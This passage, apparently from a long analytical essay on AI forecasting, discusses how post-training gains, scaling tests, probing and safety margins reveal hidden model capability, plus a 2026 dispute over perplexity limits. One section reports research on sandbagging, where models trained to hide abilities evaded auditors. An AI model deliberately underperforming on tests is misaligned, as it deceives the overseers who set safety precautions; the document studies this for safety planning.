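The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether half-finished versions of the new method are useful. If they are, companies will invest in them and the improvement will be visible for years. The machine learning cases mostly fit this pattern, and on the broader measures their gains equaled at most a few years of earlier progress. They are much weaker evidence about a method that cannot compete until it is almost complete, because such a method would have no record of rising scores to extrapolate.

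## Testing for hidden capacity in advance, and planning safety without certainty

After developers test and release a model, they and their customers add tools, rewrite the software around it and sometimes train it further. A safety test covers only the model as it was when tested, so a model that passed can later cross a danger threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would consider a model dangerous if it completed half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and that a new model completes 20%. Suppose also that each doubling of training compute multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Reaching 50% would then take about 11 times as much compute. Improvements made after training can have the same effect as extra compute:

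| Compute-equivalent gain from later improvements | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 5-fold | 39% |
| 10-fold | 49% |
| 20-fold | 59% |
| 25-fold | 62% |

One fivefold improvement leaves the model below the danger level, but two would take it to 62% if their effects multiplied. Improvements often overlap, though, as the transformer's parts did, and if these two gave only a tenfold gain together, the model would reach just under 50%. The developer has to decide on precautions while knowing only the 20%.

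### How large the later gains have been

In their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve AI models after their initial training: tools, prompts, surrounding programs, methods of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

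Reasoning training has since produced large gains too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, although their base models predict text almost equally well, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If Anthropic's version has a similar scale to Epoch's, this 15.5-point difference equals about a year of progress, even at the faster rate since reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

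Reasoning training takes substantial work, but some gains take much less. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC puzzles nearly tripled when the program running the model kept the model's earlier reasoning.

### Training several sizes

Developers can train a design at several sizes to find out whether it has a steep scaling curve. This would have revealed the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, and 34 layers were enough to show the advantage of residual networks. It would have worked badly in the humanoid's U-maze, where performance improved little below 64 layers. It also cannot detect an ability that a model has but does not express, or show that a model would improve unusually easily with changes the tester has not tried.

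The method forecasts prediction error much better than it forecasts particular abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. This is a serious gap for safety because a developer needs to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous.

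### Fine-tuning a weaker model first

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to close this gap for abilities that every current model lacks. They fine-tuned versions of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter language models, saved during pretraining, on a task. The fine-tuned models began to beat random guessing earlier in pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, this happened earlier still.

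They described the pattern with two formulas:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\ 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error after pretraining and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at its floor $B$ until the error drops below $E(D)$, and then rises with slope $A$. The researchers fitted the other constants to the fine-tuned models. They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to estimate the error at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

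Snell and colleagues' predictions came close on all four benchmarks they tried. In some cases, the predictions were accurate even when based on models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so that is roughly a year's warning. However, the researchers already knew when the ability had appeared in larger models, and a tester has to know which ability to look for. The method predicts sudden gains from scaling up a given design, but it can miss gains from a new kind of training.

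Researchers have looked for signs of how well a model will respond to reasoning training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first to imitate worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama models, scores before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Going through the same worked solutions eight times instead of twice raised a model's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterwards.

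Two other measurements gave better predictions: the model's error on worked solutions it had not seen, and pass@k with a large number of attempts. Using them raised the share of variation explained by up to 50 percentage points. They are practical tests of how easy a model is to improve, but only by this type of training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why the starting model matters so much. In the worst case, training that checks only whether final answers are right may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model.

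The best predictor of a model's gains from further training may be a version of it that somebody has already improved. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that independent runs of reinforcement learning on the same base model tend to fix the same problems. Models that had already been through this training therefore predicted the gains better than any measurement made before it.

One company's gains may also give warning of another's. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observed that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes but reached Anthropic later. If that is right, OpenAI's gains gave about a year's warning of Anthropic's. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with research, and two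 trend breaks are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Looking inside a model

Probing, or examining a network's internal signals, is better suited to finding abilities that are present but not expressed. Park, Okawa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) with small image generators trained to draw simple objects. They left one combination of features, such as a particular color and size, out of the training images. At a certain point in training, the network could produce the missing combination if the researchers adjusted its internal signals directly, but ordinary prompts for it kept failing until later.

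Park and colleagues knew exactly which ability to look for and which signals represented it. A large language model has far more abilities and signals. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team trained some models to hide abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Fine-tuning restored the hidden abilities, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

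Outside testers face a further disadvantage when they have little access to the model. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that a government institute had probably received only shallow access to that model before its release. With more time and later techniques, users might then find dangerous abilities that the institute had missed. Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn safety filters down or off, which removes one reason an ability might stay hidden.

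Probing gives little information about how a design will perform at a larger size. It may show how easily a network can change, as it did for the two networks that produced the same skull image, but nobody has confirmed this in large models.

### Trying small changes

A more direct way to measure how easily a system can be improved is to make many small changes to it and see how much each one helps. A measurement of this kind, taken from the coding agents' descendants, predicted the agents' potential better than their own scores did. This approach can also reveal unexpressed abilities, because some of the changes will be better prompts or tools.

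It can miss a gain that needs several changes at once, as in the deep reinforcement learning networks. A short trial can also favor the wrong model. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the models that improved fastest at the start of reinforcement learning did not always finish highest. Finally, small changes to a small model provide no information about a scaling curve.

### Margins and repeated tests

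Since no test covers everything, developers have added safety margins. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra compute. It set warning levels about sixfold below the danger level. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

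In the worked example, the model that scored 20% would pass with a sixfold margin, which sets the warning level at 26%, but not with a twentyfold margin, which sets it at 15%. The three-month rule matters as much as the margin because it accounts for improvements made to a model after its training ends.

By 2026, Anthropic's tests under its policy also measured the pace of progress. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview combined many benchmarks into one capability score and tracked it over time. The method places models and benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty, so it works even when models were tested on different benchmarks. It can detect faster progress only after the gains have occurred.

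Anthropic is also experimenting with a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks is long enough to try better prompts and tools, but probably too short to discover a new training method.

Tests just before release can also come too late, because a model may already be dangerous when only its developers can use it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the latest of which is well ahead of the company's best public model.

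### When others have the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when somebody invents a better technique, and can restrict it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy and improve them, and nobody can recall every copy. Tests before publication therefore have to allow for years of improvements by other people.

Some of those improvements depend on models that do not exist yet. Alibaba published its 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Training on R1's solutions improved the Qwen model far more than reinforcement learning did, so even a perfect test of the model's response to reinforcement learning would have missed the larger gain.

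A reasonable precaution is to fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks before publishing it, using better data and more compute than most outsiders have. The result gives a lower limit on what others might achieve. Developers should allow a wider safety margin above that limit than they would for a model they can still withdraw.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress by perplexity. When a base model reads a text of $N$ tokens and assigns probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity is

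$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. This is the same prediction error that scaling laws describe, also called pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that later techniques mostly harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict text. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. The passage proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Constantin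 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity is appealing as a warning of hidden capacity because developers can measure it before they add reasoning training or tools. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, lower prediction error after pretraining correlated almost perfectly with higher scores after reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect before the added training or tools release the capacity.

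Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and three objections:

1. Perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.
2. Developers can make the number look worse without weakening the model, for instance by adjusting how they train it.
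3. A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of behavior that people did not intend, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is strong. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals more than a year of OpenAI's progress in log-perplexity at its 2022–2025 rate, and it is in the wrong direction. Snell and colleagues found that models with equal prediction error performed alike even after fine-tuning, but the gap doesn't conflict with that finding because the models in their study all received the same later training. Perplexity can't measure how much later training a model has had, though it may measure what that training has to build on.

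The problem in the second objection can arise by accident, because log-perplexity is averaged per token and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage carries 1,200 units of total uncertainty for each of two models. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Dividing total uncertainty by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment was easy. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Davidmanheim considers pretraining perplexity harder to game than most measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

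Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover many of the gains that perplexity misses. But they describe a finished model, so they can miss capacity that nobody has unlocked yet.

### When the yardsticks disagree

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that log-perplexity barely changed in OpenAI's published data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The models still improved in that period, mostly through later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

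Capability indexes show no change matching the sudden drop in OpenAI's perplexity. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in a December note that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can drive benchmark scores without changing perplexity much. Another possibility, more worrying for safety, is that the newest base models have capacity that later training has not yet brought out. The drop might also be partly an artifact, since OpenAI measured perplexity on a small set of its own code.

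The drop may be a case of hidden capacity to scale. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its research continued. Once it solved that problem, it could apply two years of improved methods at once, with much more compute. This seems a likely explanation, and nobody could have inferred it from the flat curve beforehand.

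A badly designed deliberate limit could create the same situation. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that if companies stop at a capability limit but continue their research, better methods accumulate, and progress may jump when the limit ends. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it possible that many new methods only show their value at larger scale. If so, compute caps would also slow the research itself, but those methods would be hard to evaluate until the cap was lifted.

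Training compute is also a poor measure of capability by itself. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations per training run, and often far fewer. Any single number leaves out some conditions that a gain depends on. A sensible rule would use perplexity, finished capability and compute together, and treat a large discrepancy between them as a reason for more tests.

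### What wide margins cost

Caution can delay useful systems, and the worked example gives a way to estimate the delay. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and nothing else changes, a twentyfold safety margin triggers precautions about ten months earlier than a sixfold one. If the precaution is to withhold the model, users lose ten months of a system that might never have become dangerous, including some who would have used it for medical research or to defend computers against attack. A careful company may also fall behind a competitor with a smaller safety margin.

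The evidence for very wide safety margins is weak. Large jumps have been uncommon in the history of technology, and we know of most cases of hidden capacity only because the gains occurred. A developer who assumes the worst about every model will usually be wrong.

Some precautions do not require delay. Stronger security, closer monitoring and another round of tests have little effect on users, so a developer can justify them on fairly weak evidence. Withholding a useful model for a year requires better evidence, such as a fine-tuned version that comes close to the danger level. Publishing the weights is the hardest decision to reverse, so it requires the widest safety margin.
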